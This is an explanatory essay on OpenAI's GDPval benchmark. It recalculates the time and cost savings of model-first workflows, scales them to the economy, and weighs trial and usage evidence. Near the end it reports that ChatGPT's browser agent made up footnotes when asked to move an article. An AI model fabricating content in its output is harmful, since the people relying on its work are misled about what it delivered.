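Ethan Mollick, a business school professor at the University of Pennsylvania, cited the model-first estimate in *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, a September 2025 essay in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He wrote that experts using the workflow would get work done "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper". The first figure is right if "faster" refers to work done per hour, though the time saved per task is only 28%. The second is too high. The estimated cost saving is 39%, and a 60% saving would require unaided work to cost 2.5 times as much as the model-first workflow.

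Mollick also describes a different workflow from the one used to calculate the published savings. His expert tries the model a couple of times, with corrections or better instructions, and then takes over. The published figures assume unlimited attempts, so an expert who stops after two would save less, unless the corrections make the model more likely to succeed.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2, Mollick posted that it "wins 71% of the time" against human experts. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of the model, presents this alongside Peter Wildeford's comment that "I have no clue what GDPval actually measures". The 71% counts ties as wins, as Mollick later made clear in 2026.

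*Management as AI superpower*, an essay in One Useful Thing, turns the paper's reasoning into a rule for deciding when to delegate. The rule adds the time spent writing the request to the break-even calculation. In the essay's example, a seven-hour task with a 72% chance of success and an hour of evaluation, one try would save three hours on average.

Those inputs give a saving of about four hours, because a 72% chance of avoiding seven hours of work is worth 5.04 hours and evaluation takes one hour. Mollick also mentions the time it takes to write prompts, but that would have to be another hour to bring the saving down to three. He may have used the paper's inputs for the calculation and rounded them in the text. With 404 minutes per task and 113.5 minutes per attempt, the average saving is 0.72 × 404 − 113.5 = 177 minutes, or just under three hours. In that case his three-hour figure is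 correct but his one hour for evaluation is too low, because GDPval's graders took 109 minutes on average.

Comparing this figure with later ones requires accounting for the length of the evaluation. gentic.news' *GPT-5.4 Matches Human Experts on Professional Tasks 82% of the Time* credits Mollick with a newer analysis, in which GPT-5.4 saves 4 hours and 38 minutes on a seven-hour task. At an 82% success rate, that saving implies an attempt of about 66 minutes. The saving is 98 minutes larger than in the essay, of which 42 minutes come from the ten-point rise in the success rate and 56 from assuming a quicker attempt. With the paper's inputs, the saving at 82% would be 3 hours and 38 minutes.

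### The formula with newer models

OpenAI has not published savings estimates for its later models, but anyone can put those models' GDPval scores into the formula. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives that model a score of 84.9% wins or ties. The table below keeps GPT-5's times and costs and changes only the win rate.

| Model | Win rate, with ties | Speed: one try | Speed: repeated tries | Cost: one try | Cost: repeated tries |
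|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (published figures) | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.18 | 1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72% | 1.78 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 3.02 | 2.56 | 3.53 |

With GPT-5.5, one try would cut the average time from 404 minutes to about 175, including 109 minutes of review. The speed ratio for repeated tries is already 85% of the 3.56 limit set by review time. Other companies' models would also save time by this calculation. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model in OpenAI's comparison, wins or ties 67.3% of the time, above the break-even rate of about 28%.

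Holding the model's time fixed probably overstates the speedup from newer models. TeamDay's *Knowledge Work Disruption* puts GPT-5.2 at 11 times faster than experts, which would mean about 37 minutes per deliverable instead of the assumed 4.5. If the expert sits idle while the model runs, the speed ratios for GPT-5.2 fall to 1.56 for one try and 2.00 for repeated tries. An expert who does other work in the meantime loses much less time.

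The repeated-try figures are also too high if a model keeps failing on the same tasks, so the one-try ratio of 2.32 is a safer estimate for GPT-5.5.

There is no comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI reported no GDPval result for it, according to EconoTimes (2026).

### From one task to the whole economy

Economists often make the step from tasks to the economy with a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It implies that when one part of an efficient economy becomes cheaper to run, overall productivity rises by roughly the proportional saving times that part's share of the economy. Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). With adoption as a separate factor, the calculation is

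aggregate saving ≈ cost share of the affected tasks × adoption × saving per task

Acemoglu estimated that within ten years firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, at an average cost saving of about 15%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade. His saving per task happens to be about the same as GPT-5's one-try cost saving of 15%. The total gain is small because AI affects such a small share of tasks, and GDPval does not estimate that share.

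No growth forecast appears to have used 1.39 or 1.63 as its saving per task. It is easy to see what a careless one would look like, though. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States, and multiplying that by the savings discussed so far gives these sums:

| Saving | Where it comes from | Share of $3 trillion, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | GPT-5, one try | $0.5 trillion |
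| 39% | GPT-5, repeated tries | $1.2 trillion |
| 99% | The "100x cheaper" claim | $3 trillion |

All three calculations apply the savings to the whole $3 trillion, as if all of it paid for GDPval-style tasks and workers handed every task to the model. But a nurse's salary also pays for treating patients, and a sales manager's for meetings and calls. Suppose half the paid time goes to suitable tasks and workers try the model on a third of them. Savings of 15% and 39% would then be worth $75 billion and $195 billion a year, or about 0.2% and 0.6% of US GDP. Both fractions are invented, and together they reduce the savings to a sixth of what they would be on the whole $3 trillion.

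The savings percentages are also averages that give every occupation equal weight, although general managers, registered nurses and software developers together earn about 35% of the $3 trillion. An estimate for the economy would have to weight savings by pay and account for what happens to the freed time. When a lawyer finishes a brief two hours early, output rises only if the lawyer or someone else does something useful with those two hours.

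The $3 trillion sum leaves out review, and it also relies on Hulten's theorem, which is an approximation for small changes. If some tasks became a hundred times cheaper, they would make up almost none of total costs, and the work that people still do by hand would limit any further gain.

Other omissions tend to make the sums too low. The sums exclude occupations outside the 44, and clients might buy more legal briefs or financial analyses if these cost less. Each sum represents a one-time change in the level of costs, so a saving of $1.2 trillion a year would not add another $1.2 trillion to output every year.

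### Evidence from people doing real work

Randomised trials can measure how AI changes the time a task takes, which GDPval had to calculate. In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 issues in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose the issues on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

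Lijo reanalysed METR's data and found a slowdown of either 19% or 24%, depending on how the times were averaged. Each issue was done only once, either with or without AI, so Lijo could say only that AI had helped on somewhere between 3% and 82% of issues.

Developers in the trial used tools older than GPT-5 and could use them however they liked, so the result doesn't contradict the 1.39. But it shows how poorly AI could perform on work that relies on years of familiarity with a project, and GDPval largely excludes such work. Trials with more self-contained tasks found gains. In trials that Lijo collects, programmers using the coding assistant Copilot finished one such task in 56% less time, and consultants with AI were 25% faster on tasks that suited the model. On a consulting task chosen to be just beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were again faster, but 19 percentage points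 less likely to get the right answer.

METR reported a follow-up study with newer tools in early 2026. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, a 1.22x speedup, and newly recruited developers took about 4% less. Both margins of error included zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and didn't submit tasks they would have wanted it for. This probably made the measured gains too small.

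Speeding up one step can also add little to the output of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, with everything else unchanged, releases would rise by about 30%. This is only one possible explanation, since the extra code may also have been less valuable. A forecast that treated the rise in coding activity as a rise in software output would be far too high.

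Workers' own estimates are more favorable. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI enterprise usage surges 8x amid Google “code red”*, reports that workers using OpenAI's business tools say they save an average of 40 to 60 minutes a day, or 8% to 13% of an eight-hour day. To save that much at GPT-5's repeated-try saving of 28%, they would have to use the workflow for 30% to 45% of their usual work. At the one-try saving of 11%, they would have to use it for at least three-quarters of their work, which seems implausible.

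The workers may be overestimating their savings, as METR's developers did. They may also be using AI for tasks that are much quicker to check than GDPval's. OpenAI reports that writing and communication are the most common uses of ChatGPT at work, and checking an email takes far less time than GDPval's 109 minutes.

### GDPval as a leading indicator

OpenAI argues that benchmarks like GDPval are needed because economic data arrive too late. In its announcement, it points out that the internet and smartphones took more than a decade to become widely adopted after their invention, and argues that the clearest way to understand AI's potential is to look at what models can already do. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) makes a related point by comparing AI to steam engines and semiconductors, which created much of their value only after firms had found ways to use them at scale.

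Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that GDPval has fallen short as a leading indicator. GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts within months of the benchmark's release, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. According to the essay, benchmarks in general have this problem because researchers need tasks they can evaluate quickly and regularly. They therefore choose clean, closed-ended ones, and success on these doesn't carry over to messy work.

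Its author then tried to delegate three tasks from Epoch AI's own work. One was a newsletter article based on supplied data. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a draft and revised it twice, in response to about forty comments in total. The revisions added missing graphs and links, but so many small errors remained that the author preferred to rewrite the article from scratch. Mollick recommends much the same workflow, but here it added time. Another task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes a person about two hours. Claude had trouble copying and pasting the text, and ChatGPT's browser agent made up the footnotes.

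Small economic effects a few months after parity are consistent with both positions, because OpenAI also expects adoption to take years. The failed attempts at delegation are stronger evidence because the author already used AI heavily, so slow adoption can't explain them. But they involve one person, models from early 2026 and tasks that the author picked partly for their difficulty.

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, argues that productivity data won't show an AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, think benchmarks shouldn't be based on shares of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from sectors that can earn a high return on the most advanced models, and their benchmark leaves out government, real estate and insurance. If they are right, GDPval's average across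 nine sectors would be a poor guide to early gains, even if its estimates of the savings on each task were accurate.

OpenAI has since examined whether GDPval scores are related to how businesses use its models. In *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied users of ChatGPT's business plans around three model releases. Weekly requests per active user to the most advanced reasoning models rose 3.5-fold between April and November 2026, while all requests rose 1.4-fold. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that departments tended to shift towards advanced models faster when GPT-5.6 had improved more on their GDPval tasks, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments.

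Mokski and Sarkar conclude that benchmarks may help to forecast usage but don't account for everything that influences it. Their correlation only weakly supports the claim about forecasting. Differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth, and with only 19 departments, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship. The link between capability and use may also change over time. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) describes an estimate that a 10-point rise in model intelligence is associated with 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025.

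Usage is also an ambiguous measure of savings. People send more requests when a model is useful, but an expert who rejects two outputs and asks for a third sends three times as many requests as one who accepts the first.
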